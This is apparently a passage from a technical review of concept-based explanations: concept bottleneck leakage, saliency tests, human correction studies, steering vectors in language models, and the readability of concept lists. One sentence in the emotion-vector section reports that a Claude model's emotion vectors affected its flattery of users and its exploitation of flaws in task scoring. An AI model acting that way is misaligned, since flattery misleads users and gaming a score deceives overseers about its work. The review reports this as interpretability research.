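This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the predictions now depend on what the concepts mean. The nonlinear model reached 85.5% with relevant concepts, so it must have been right about 60% of the time with random words, whereas guessing would give 1%. Even with relevant concepts, it was less accurate than an ordinary linear classifier on the same activations, which reached 91.3%. With a stronger image network, the gap shrank to half a percentage point (96.1% against 96.6%). Tapli and colleagues say these models still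 need testing for hidden information in the concept scores.

### How a concept score can contain the answer

A concept score leaks when it carries information about the output beyond what the concept itself provides. Suppose the correct output is "yes" if either of two concepts is present, but the model's list includes only the first. During joint training, g can learn to output these scores for it:

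| First concept | Second concept (not listed) | Correct output | Score for the first concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Either | Yes | 0.9 |
| Absent | Present | Yes | 0.4 |
| Absent | Absent | No | 0.1 |

The concept predictions are perfect if scores above 0.5 count as "present". If f outputs "yes" whenever the score exceeds 0.25, its output is always right too, even for inputs where the only listed concept is absent. But if someone checks an input with a score of 0.4, confirms that the listed concept is absent and changes the score to 0, the output wrongly switches to "no", because this accurate correction removes the hidden information that the model used.

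Parisini and colleagues give a medical example in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If the model's score for tumour grade also encodes clues about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

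They found four main causes of leakage:

- The list of concepts is incomplete.
- The concept scores can hold more information than the labels, as when a yes-or-no concept gets an unlimited range of values.
- The final step is too simple for the true relation between concepts and output.
- Training gives the concept labels too little weight.

Increasing λ reduced leakage but never removed it, and very high values sometimes prevented the model from learning the task.

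### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues define the concepts-task leakage of concept i as

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted score, cᵢ is the true label and y is the correct output. The entropy H(y) measures how uncertain the output is before any score or label is known, and the mutual information I measures how much of that uncertainty a score or label removes. In the example, suppose each concept is present in half of the inputs, independently of the other. The true label for the first concept removes 38% of the uncertainty about the output, while the leaking score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. A companion measure compares pairs of concepts in the same way to detect scores that carry extra information about each other.

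Leakage may not show up in accuracy at all. On one synthetic dataset, two models were both about 99% accurate on the concepts and on the output. When Parisini and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model's output accuracy rose to 100% and the other's fell to about 70%. Across eight settings, the correlation between the leakage measure and the damage from such corrections ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

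A low leakage score can be misleading, though. The measure is calculated one concept at a time, so it misses information that appears only when several concept scores are combined. It also assumes that the output depends on the concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of model scored 0.002, against 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

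*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The labels then contain no information about the output, so high accuracy can only come from leakage. A second test compares a trained model's accuracy when it uses its own concept predictions with its accuracy when it is given all the true concepts. A label-free model leaked strongly in these tests. The shuffling test measures how much a design can leak, and a model trained on correct labels may leak less.

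### What it costs to stop the leak

The simplest remedy is to train the parts independently and round each concept score to 0 or 1. In the example, 0.4 and 0.1 both become 0, and the hidden information disappears. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measured almost no leakage in models that pass on yes-or-no concepts. They compared these with models that pass on graded scores or whole vectors, and with an ordinary ResNet50:

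| Dataset | Yes-or-no concepts | Graded scores or vectors | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part (objects and their parts) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet (objects and their parts) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true yes-or-no labels was right only about 12% of the time. The graded models were right more than 70% of the time, so most of their accuracy must have come from information that isn't in the concept labels. Their concept accuracy of 98% to 99% did not reveal the problem. The amount of accuracy lost by preventing leakage therefore depends mainly on the concept list. The loss was close to zero for birds, where the species-level labels nearly determine the answer, and more than 60 points for PartImageNet.

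Other remedies restrict what each prediction can use. *Concept Flow Models* arranges the classes in a tree and gives each branching point its own small set of concepts. A tree with m branching points needs about m times as many random concepts to separate the classes as a single list does, so leakage is harder but still possible.

Some designs accept leakage in return for accuracy. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector instead of one number, which leaves more room for other information. According to Parisini and colleagues, these models keep essentially the same accuracy on CUB after losing up to 90% of their concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that they may be less interpretable than standard bottleneck models for this reason. Other designs add a side channel that carries information from the input to the output, bypassing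 the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forcing such a model to use only its concepts can greatly reduce its accuracy. A side channel is at least visible in the design, so users know the list of concepts is incomplete.

### Whether the model looks at the beak

A score for "yellow beak" should depend on the beak. Alshami and colleagues tested this with the energy pointing game. For each concept, they made a saliency map and calculated

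EPG = positive values inside the concept's labelled region / positive values in the whole image

With Grad-CAM, a common method for making saliency maps, the models averaged 0.26 to 0.40 on CUB, 0.11 to 0.17 on PartImageNet and 0.06 to 0.07 on Pascal-Part. So most of the highlighted evidence for a concept lay outside the concept.

These scores are hard to judge on their own. A map that highlights the whole image evenly scores the fraction of the image that the region covers, so 0.06 would be three times chance for a part that covers 2% of the image. The scores also depend on how the map is made. When Guided Grad-CAM was used instead, the CUB scores rose to between 0.53 and 0.68.

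A second test, which doesn't need maps, uses synthetic birds in which one of the species' normal attributes is replaced with another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is below chance, and recognised that the old one was missing in 50% to 61%. Alshami and colleagues suggest that the models memorise a set of attributes for each species. Species-level labels encourage this, because a network can predict them perfectly by recognising the species and producing its usual attributes. The model would then predict "yellow beak" because it had already recognised the bird, so the explanation would be backwards.

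### Corrections by real people

Simulated corrections still work well in recent models. Shi and colleagues used them to raise accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and from 76.5% to 83.2% on CUB. They also shuffled which concept each correction applied to, and concluded that the benefit depended on matching the right names to the right scores. But real users have to notice errors before they can correct them, and they also make mistakes.

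In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues had 12 dermatology experts each diagnose ten skin lesions with help from a bottleneck model. Seven changed at least one concept. They were 78.6% accurate and the other five were 78.0% accurate, but the groups were too small to rule out a real difference. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice. Correcting concepts made players agree with the model more often, without a significant gain in accuracy. The corrections usually made the concept scores more accurate, but they improved the model's predictions only when the model was weak. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weigh the concepts differently from people.

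Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) report the largest test so far in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They randomly assigned 705 people to four levels of support. In one study, participants had to spot fraudulent emails, and in the other, they had to distinguish two species of sparrow. Each model used six concepts and was right on eight of the ten items each person saw.

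| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

People did better with the concepts than with no support, but the three kinds of AI support did not differ significantly in either study. When the model misclassified an email, though, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

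About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows with changeable concepts to 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone (p = 0.049). This is weak evidence, because the people who chose to make changes may have been more careful anyway. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, so motivation is unlikely to explain the whole increase. They conclude that corrections help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to see and people use the feature. That seems plausible, but the two studies differed in several ways, so they can't show which condition matters most.

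### When to build the concepts in

A concept bottleneck suits tasks that experts already define through a short list of visible concepts, as with the knee grades. It also requires labels for individual images and users who have time to correct the model. Before any training on images, Parisini and colleagues recommend trying to predict the output from the true concept labels, first with a weighted sum and then with more flexible models. If even the flexible models do badly, the list is missing something important. A bottleneck that uses yes-or-no concepts will then be inaccurate, and one that uses graded scores will probably leak. If the true labels predict the output well, independent training with yes-or-no concepts is the safest starting point. Graded scores are worth using only if they clearly improve accuracy and the model passes a leakage test.

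Explaining a model after training makes more sense when the model is already in use, when the concepts cover only part of the task, or when the aim is to find out what an ordinary network has learned. Replacing the network with a bottleneck model would not achieve that last aim.

The two approaches also work together, because g is itself a network that can learn shortcuts. If a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray raises the score for bone spurs, the explanation will list bone spurs but not the tag. An analyst can detect this with the edits from the audit above by also recording how the concept scores change.

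## Named concept vectors in language models

Most of the networks discussed so far assign an input to a class, but a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and adds one of them to the text. Researchers compute concept vectors for these models in nearly the same way as for image classifiers. If a model writes a rude reply, for example, they can use a vector for anger to check whether its activations resembled those for angry texts. They can then change the activations to test whether this resemblance affected the reply.

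### A score for every word

The concept vector is again usually a difference of means: the mean activations for texts that express the concept minus the mean for texts that don't. But a layer of a language model produces a separate list of activations for each token, so the analyst first has to average over the tokens of each text or pick one position, such as the last token.

With a vector v of length 1, the concept's score at a token is the dot product h · v, where h is the token's list of activations. To steer the model, the analyst adds the vector to the activations while the model is running:

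h′ = h + αv

Steering adds α times the concept vector v to a token's activations, so α sets the strength of the change. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and a token has activations (1, 0), so its score is 0.6. Steering with α = 2 changes the activations to (2.2, 1.6) and the score to 2.6. The later layers then use the new activations, and the analyst checks whether the text changes.

The position matters because most language models pass information only forwards through a text. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activations at "bar" are the same in both sentences, so no vector can separate the two meanings there. The method of combining the scores also matters. If one word in a 20-word sentence scores 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the maximum is 5. The maximum suits a concept that comes up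 once, and the average suits a tone that runs through the whole text.

A language model has no fixed classes, so the analyst also has to choose what to measure as the output. If the prompt asks for a one-word answer, the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative" can replace a class's logit. For longer replies, researchers usually use another language model to rate the text.

### Examples written by a model

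Few collections of text are labeled for character traits, so researchers often generate the examples. *Persona Matters* (2026), which studies how steering affects short answers and their grading, uses a typical procedure for seven traits. For each trait, the researchers wrote five instructions that encourage it and five that encourage its opposite. They generated answers to 20 questions under both kinds of instruction, scored them with GPT-4.1-mini, and kept only those that scored at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. The trait's vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of answers, in a layer about halfway through the model.

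Prompting a model to write the examples is much cheaper than collecting labels from people, but the resulting vector represents how a model writes when told to have a trait. A model told to be dishonest may produce obvious lies, and a vector computed from them might miss a subtle evasion. Testing the vector on another kind of text can reveal some of these failures. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) presents directions for five personality traits, learned from questionnaire items. The directions also separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of each trait, so they represented more than the format of a questionnaire.

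### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely used comparison of methods. They tested 500 concepts in two layers of each of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, they used 72 passages containing it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 ordinary replies from the Gemma model being tested.

The detection test measured how often a method ranked a passage with the concept above one without it. Some of the passages without the concept used a related word in a different sense, such as a text about the card game bridge when the concept was bridges over water. In the steering test, a language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0.

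| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference of means and the linear classifier detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means was more than twice as good at steering. This fits Pahde and colleagues' argument that a classifier's vector can deviate from the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

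A classifier that only counted words, without using the Gemma models, did almost as well as the best vectors. A detection score of 0.942 is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents the meaning of a concept rather than its typical vocabulary. Each vector may also partly represent a difference in writing style, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the training passages with the concept and Gemma wrote the ones without it.

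Prompting was far better than any vector at steering. That matters a lot for controlling a model but less for explaining it, since a prompt changes many activations at once and doesn't show which of them mattered. Still, a vector that has only a small effect on the text may capture only a small part of what the model uses.

The low score for sparse autoencoders was partly due to poor labels. Jørgensen and Hansen matched the autoencoder's patterns to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose the steering strength separately for each pattern. They found that steering then worked almost as well as LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model, but not as well as prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches between patterns and tags, after removing patterns that seemed unlikely to steer well. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues,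 who sampled their 500 concepts from the existing labels of the autoencoders' patterns.

### Emotion vectors and sentiment

Researchers at Anthropic found emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influenced its preferences and its tendency to flatter users and to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two much smaller models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B, use emotion vectors when they judge whether a text is positive or negative.

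Researchers computed eight vectors, for emotions such as joy, gratitude, anger and fear, from 7,417 human-labelled texts. Each vector is the mean activation for one emotion minus the average of the means for the other seven. They chose the layer where the vectors worked best for recognising emotions, without using sentiment labels.

A simple classifier given only a tweet's eight emotion scores could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 88.7% accuracy using scores from the smaller model and 90.7% using scores from the larger one. This shows that sentiment can be predicted from the emotion scores, but not that the models use them.

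To test whether the models use the emotion vectors, Khan and colleagues removed the part of each activation that lay along them and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random directions. Activations may extend much further along some directions than others, so they adjusted how much of the emotion component they removed until both removals changed the activations by the same amount. On 600 tweets, removing emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than removing random ones in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger one. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were about 0.6 points and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

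This is decent evidence that the emotion directions affect judgements of tweets, but the effect is small: about 14 and 7 tweets out of 600. This effect may understate how much the models rely on emotion, because matching the size of the changes can mean removing only part of the emotion component. The models may also encode sentiment in other directions, which would keep their answers correct when the emotion directions are removed. Khan and colleagues conclude that the vectors affect sentiment judgements without establishing that the mechanism is specifically emotional.

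### Topic, wording and answer labels

A text vector can respond to the wrong cue, as an image vector can. According to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), contrasting texts often differ in length, syntax, shared words and answer format as well as in the intended concept. For example, if polite texts are longer than rude ones, the "polite" vector may partly represent length.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how much a skewed mix of topics in the examples damages concept vectors. They computed the vector for each of ten AxBench concepts twice, once from examples with a natural mix of topics and once from examples of which about 90% came from one group of topics. Each vector was the concept's mean minus the average of the means for all the concepts. With the skewed examples, the vector's cosine similarity to the topic direction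 reached 0.85, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

Their remedy uses the examples for the other concepts. A direction along which those examples also vary a lot probably represents something general, such as topic. For a target concept t, the method computes

A = Sₜ − r · S̄

Sₜ measures how far the target's activations lie from the common centre in each direction, and S̄ is the average of the same quantity for the other concepts. The number r sets how strongly the method penalises shared directions. The method keeps the directions in which A is largest and projects the original vector onto them.

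Suppose politeness affects the first activation and topic affects the second, and all the polite examples lie at (3, 4) relative to the centre. The original vector then points along (0.6, 0.8), mostly towards topic. Suppose also that the other concepts' examples have a mean square of 1 in the first activation and 100 in the second, and that the two activations are uncorrelated. If r = 1 and only one direction is kept, the new vector is (0.99, 0.13), which points almost entirely towards politeness.

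In the experiment, the corrected vectors scored 0.543 with the skewed examples, almost as high as the 0.583 reached when the researchers used topic labels to remove the topic direction. But the method can only remove cues that vary among the other concepts. If every concept's positive examples came from GPT-4o-mini, the method could not remove that model's style, because the style would not vary among the concepts.

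Corrected vectors sometimes also did better than prompting. In Gemma 2 9B, they scored 89.4 out of 100 for expressing emotions and 82.4 for personality traits, while an instruction scored 76.7 and 70.4. On AxBench, the instruction scored higher, with 1.03 against 0.84 for the vectors. But the instruction was a weak baseline on some tasks, and it lowered Gemma's score on a truthfulness test from 79.5 to 71.9. Xenos and colleagues also tuned the steering for each concept, while the instruction was a single short sentence.

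Answer labels can also distort a concept vector. Suppose a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and an analyst builds a vector for correct reasoning by subtracting the mean activation for wrong answers from the mean for right ones. If most of the right answers are "entailment" and most of the wrong ones are "contradiction", the vector will largely represent a preference for the word "entailment". Steering the model with this vector could then raise accuracy on a test where "entailment" is usually right, without improving the model's reasoning. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this problem and suggests balancing the labels within both the right and wrong sets.

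Even correct emotion vectors may depend heavily on vocabulary. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that most of the relations between an open model's emotion vectors were already present before the first layer, where each token is represented by a fixed list of numbers that doesn't depend on context. The exception was arousal, the difference between calm and excited emotions, which developed in the layers. To separate emotion from vocabulary, an analyst could test a fear vector on texts that describe a frightening situation without using any words for fear.

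### Filtering activations instead of adding a vector

As with images, a vector's meaning depends on the contrasting examples. In *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out that "This film is wonderful" can be contrasted with "This film is awful" or with "This film lasts two hours", which expresses no opinion.

Instead of adding a vector, the researchers used a conceptor, a filter that keeps some directions in the activations and shrinks others. It multiplies the activation along each direction by

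g = r / (r + λ)

where r is the mean square of the examples' activations along that direction, measured from their centre, and λ sets the strength of the shrinkage. With λ = 1, a direction with r = 9 keeps 90% of its value and one with r = 0.1 keeps only 9%. A filter's effect depends on the activations it receives, whereas adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount.

Both approaches were tested on five models, with 596 texts per model covering sentiment, politics and depression or wellbeing. Steering was meant to make the reply express the text's position more strongly, so a negative review should lead to a more negative reply. GPT-6-Luna compared each steered reply with the unsteered one in both orders, with neither labeled, and ties did not count as wins.

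| Method | Share of replies with stronger expression |
|---|---|
| Filter with all directions | 47.1% |
| Filter with one direction | 50.1% |
| Adding the difference of means | 13.4% |
| Scaling the activation along the difference of means | 11.8% |
| Prompting | 74.4% |
| Eight examples in the prompt | 75.1% |

Both filters beat the methods based on means for every model and every position. This advantage may come from the filter's main direction, which is the one along which the examples vary most and can differ from the difference of means. The extra directions don't explain the result, because the filter with one direction did at least as well as the full one. Making the change depend on the input doesn't explain it either, since scaling along the difference of means also does that. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues note that the variation among examples may also reflect topic or wording,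 so a filter that steers better does not necessarily represent the concept more purely.

### What successful steering shows

If adding an anger vector makes replies angrier, the later layers respond to changes in that direction. But the direction may not have contributed to a reply generated without steering, because the activations may have had no component along it. A better way to explain a particular reply is to remove the activations' component along the direction and see whether the reply changes, as Khan and colleagues did for sentiment.

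Any large change to the activations can alter the text, so researchers need to compare a concept vector's effect with that of random vectors of the same length. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports that a vector meant to increase the use of analogies raised the analogy rating from 2.74 to 3.53, while random vectors left the overall rating unchanged. Subtracting the vector from prompts that normally lead to analogies lowered their rating from 3.22 to 2.41. The researchers also checked that the vector wasn't just making the text simpler. Khan and colleagues got a less clear result when they combined their emotion vectors into one direction from negative to positive. At least one of 50 random directions moved the models' answers more than this direction did, until they removed patterns common in neutral texts.

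Strong steering can also take the activations outside the range that the later layers normally receive. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know the steering direction agreed that the tone had shifted as intended. Steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. The garbled text shows that steering changed the output, but it is little evidence of how the model normally expresses anger.

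One precaution when steering with a concept vector is to limit the strength of the push. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), which uses vectors that range from negative to positive feeling, sets the maximum at the strongest push that still leaves the text coherent. Another is to follow a curved path through activations like those the model normally produces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that such paths kept the outputs close to natural ones, whereas straight lines moved the outputs far from them.

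In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, steered activations almost never exactly match those of any real prompt. This is mainly because there are only countably many prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and steering is very unlikely to shift an activation onto another of these points. The result is a good reason not to assume that a prompt could produce the steered behaviour. But it holds even for a tiny shift that leaves the output text unchanged, so it doesn't show that steered activations are far from normal ones. Their experiments give more direct evidence of distance, because they searched for prompts that would reproduce the steered activations in three models, and the closest activations they found were still far away.

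Successfully steering a model with a vector doesn't show that the vector's direction is the only one that works. If an output has the gradient (1, 2), its slope along the vector (0.6, 0.8) is 2.2. Adding (2, −1) to the vector gives (2.6, −0.2), which points in a very different direction but has the same slope, because 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) generalises this argument to all of a model's outputs, which requires a direction that affects none of them. A language model usually has more tokens in its vocabulary than activations in a layer, so there may be no such direction, though some directions may have very little effect.

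Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. They used two methods to compute vectors for five traits and found that the two vectors for each trait had similar effects on the text. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, the two vectors were more than 120 degrees apart. We would expect vectors that far apart to push the sentiment in different directions if both had strong effects. The results could also be similar because neither vector changed the text much, so the comparison needs the unsteered text as a baseline.

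Failed steering is also hard to interpret. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), bullet points and a formal tone were among the easiest styles to produce by steering, and rhymes and screenplays were among the hardest. A model that can write rhymes on request must represent them somehow, but the vector may not capture that representation. Sometimes this is because the vector is an average of activation differences that point in different directions. If two pairs of texts have differences of (3, 4) and (3, −4), each difference has a length of 5, but their mean, (3, 0), has a length of 3. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the individual differences were on average more than four times as long as the vector in the datasets where steering worked worst. An analyst can calculate this ratio before steering,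 and a high value suggests that the examples don't share one direction.

### Text models with a concept layer

Some text classifiers have a concept bottleneck like those for images. A model for beer reviews, for example, might first rate a beer's appearance, aroma, palate and taste, and then use these ratings to predict the overall score. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, compared such models with their own method, which discovers the concepts, and with an ordinary classifier, RoBERTa:

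| Reviews | Named concepts | Discovered concepts | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 66.9% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Beer | 88.3% | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Hotels | 97.9% | 98.1% | 98.1% |

One method tries to make the discovered concepts understandable during training. A language model reads the passages that most activate each concept and writes a description of it. A second language model, given only this description, highlights matching words in new passages. Training applies a penalty that grows with the difference between the highlighted words and those the classifier used.

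Using named concepts lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points compared with the ordinary classifier. But reviews suit this approach unusually well, because people often explain their overall rating through a few familiar aspects. The scores could also leak information, as they can in image models, and measuring accuracy wouldn't detect it. A model that writes free text would need a far longer list of concepts, since users can ask about almost anything. Any concept missing from the list would either be unavailable to the model or have to bypass the concept layer.

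## Presenting the explanation as a list of words

The most common way to present a concept-based explanation is as a list of concept names, each with a weight. The list fits in a report and needs no special software. But to understand why the model gave a particular output, a reader has to match the names to the input, combine the weights, and compare the total with the totals for other classes.

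### Reading the "bedroom" list

Ramaswamy and colleagues give an example with 37 concepts, which explains why a scene classifier predicted "bedroom". The weights come from a linear surrogate like those described earlier. These are the largest in each direction:

| Raises the "bedroom" score | Lowers the "bedroom" score |
|---|---|
| bed, +4.2 | coffee table, −1.5 |
| sky, +1.3 | sofa, −1.3 |
| windowpane, +0.8 | drinking glass, −1.0 |
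| blind, +0.7 | television, −0.9 |
| fan, +0.7 | sconce (a wall lamp), −0.9 |
| 9 others, +0.2 to +0.5 | 18 others, −0.1 to −0.8 |

The published list mixes the two columns and sorts the concepts by the size of their weights. To use it on a photograph, the reader decides which of the 37 concepts are visible and adds up their weights. Suppose the photograph shows a bed (+4.2), a windowpane (+0.8), a ceiling (+0.2), a carpet (+0.2), a chair (−0.8), a curtain (−0.3) and a wall (−0.3). The total is 4.0, but the reader also has to check that the other 30 concepts are absent.

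The negative weights are easy to misread. "−1.5 coffee table" means that a coffee table would lower the total, here from 4.0 to 2.5, not that the photograph has no coffee table. The weight is presumably negative because coffee tables are more typical of living rooms. An absent concept adds zero, whatever the sign of its weight, so the lack of a sofa doesn't raise the score, although a sofa would have lowered it by 1.3.

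Some weights are puzzling even to a reader who understands the arithmetic. For example, "sky" has the second-largest positive weight for an indoor room. The list alone doesn't show whether this is because many of the bedrooms had a view through a window or because of some other pattern in the probe photographs.

The total also means little by itself. In the instructions for their user study, Ramaswamy and colleagues explain "golf course" with six concepts and a constant of 3.71. A photograph with grass (+2.61) and sky (+1.85) gets 8.17, but almost half of that is the constant, which is the same for every photograph. Another photograph, with a building, a road, a person and some sky, gets 3.78 for "golf course". Its score for "street" is higher, at 5.83, but a reader who saw only the golf course list couldn't know that.

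### How many concepts a reader can handle

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this form of explanation on 125 crowd workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each person saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones that were present. The software used the ticks to calculate scores for four possible scenes, and the person then guessed which scene the model had predicted. Instead of concepts, a separate group saw ten example photographs that the model had assigned to each scene.

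| Explanation | People | Median time per photograph | Present concepts that people ticked | Model's output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 25 | 11.6 s | Not applicable | 60.0% |

People spent more time on longer lists but less on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. They also missed more on longer lists. Each person in the 32-concept group saw five photographs instead of ten, because the full set had proved too long and overwhelming.

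For the three concept groups, the last column shows how often the scene that scored highest from people's ticks matched the model's output, not how often people guessed that output themselves. The researchers had chosen photographs for which correct ticks would always give the right scene, so perfect recognition would have produced 100%, and all the errors in that column come from wrong or missing ticks. The software also added up the scores, which someone with a printed list would have to do themselves.

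Concepts had little or no advantage over examples. Both kinds of explanation were informative, since guessing among four scenes would be right 25% of the time. But the gap between 64.8% and 60.0% is small, and its standard error is nearly 8 percentage points if the standard deviations in the paper describe differences between participants. The examples were also quicker to use.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should stay within 32 concepts. Prediction accuracy doesn't support that limit, because it was almost the same with 8, 16 and 32 concepts. Accuracy probably stayed similar because the extra concepts in a long list tend to have small weights, so missing a few rarely changes which scene ranks first. The main benefit of a longer list is that it reproduces the model's output for more photographs, but the choice of photographs also hid this benefit.

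The limit of 32 concepts is based instead on recognition and preference. Recognition fell steadily as the lists grew, but the longest list in that task had 32 concepts, so the results don't show a point at which people stop coping. To measure preference, the researchers showed participants how often explanations of different lengths matched the model and asked which length they would choose. 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, which leaves 12% for the remaining option, 4 concepts. So 73% preferred 16 or fewer, and a limit of 16 seems easier to defend than 32 for general readers. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that developers debugging a model might accept a longer list in return for a closer match.

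Bogani and colleagues went further and limited their bottleneck models to six concepts, citing this study. They also left out the weights and showed each concept as a box, blue if the model had detected it and grey if it hadn't. People who could change the boxes did so more often when the model was wrong about a concept than when it was right (22% against 9% for emails, and 33% against 5% for sparrows). They were clearly comparing the words with what they saw, but they left most of the model's mistakes uncorrected, partly because about a third of the participants never changed a box.

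The choice of concepts can matter as well as their number. Sun and colleagues asked people to infer a text classifier's output from its explanation. For beer reviews, people were right 98.3% of the time with concepts discovered by the researchers' own method, and 83.3% with those from ConceptSHAP. For news articles, the figures were 86.7% and 78.3%. These scores are much higher than those for scenes, but the tasks aren't comparable. The words that illustrate a concept in a review may themselves reveal the reviewer's opinion.

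An analyst can shorten a list by dropping the small weights. *ConSim* (2025) describes experiments, some with 500 available concepts, in which language models replace human readers. The explanations include only concepts whose normalised importance exceeds 0.05, and they sort the weights into four levels. If "normalised" meant a weight's share of the combined size of all the weights, this rule would reduce the bedroom list to bed, coffee table, sky and sofa, which together make up only 36% of the combined size. The short list is far easier to read, but it should at least include a line giving the total contribution of the omitted concepts.

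### Six words for a voice

A list can also compare an input with an alternative. Zhang and Lim built a network that recognises eight emotions in short recordings of actors, and explained its predictions with six vocal cues. They chose cues that people can describe in everyday words and left out technical ones such as formant frequency. For each cue, the explanation says whether it is higher, lower or similar in the recording than in a contrasting one. This is the usual pattern for an angry voice compared with a happy one:

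| Cue | What it measures | Angry compared with happy |
|---|---|---|
| Shrillness | Share of the sound energy at high frequencies | Higher |
| Loudness | Average amplitude | Higher |
| Average pitch | Average fundamental frequency | Similar |
| Pitch range | How much the pitch varies | Similar |
| Speaking rate | Words per second | Lower |
| Proportion of pauses | Share of the recording taken up by pauses | Higher |

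These words are less exact than they seem. Zhang and Lim used the whole collection of recordings to define the correct word for each pair of emotions, and "similar" means only that they found no statistically significant difference. The network learned to reproduce these typical comparisons, and did so 71.9% of the time. An explanation can therefore be wrong about the two recordings a listener is comparing even when it is right about anger and happiness in general. In a preliminary study with 14 people, one participant disagreed that a happy clip and a surprised clip had similar speaking rates.

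The main study had five conditions:

- no explanation
- saliency, a coloured bar under the transcript that marked the moments that mattered most
- comparison clips, in which the same actor said the same sentence with other emotions
- comparison clips and the six cues
- comparison clips, cues and saliency together

Zhang and Lim recruited 175 crowd workers, assigned each to one condition and excluded 14 who never played a clip. After eight practice trials, people listened to 16 recordings and divided 100 points among the possible emotions. Their score was the number of points they gave to the correct emotion. They didn't see the network's prediction, because people in a pilot study had tended to copy it. The researchers used only recordings that the network had classified correctly, with explanations that made sense.

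People with comparison clips and cues did significantly better than people without an explanation (p = 0.0007). The improvement with clips alone was marginal (p = 0.0160), since the researchers had set a threshold of 0.005 to allow for multiple comparisons. Saliency alone didn't help, and adding its coloured bar to the clips and cues removed their benefit. People still rated the combination of all three as helpful, but none described using the parts together, and one comment suggested information overload.

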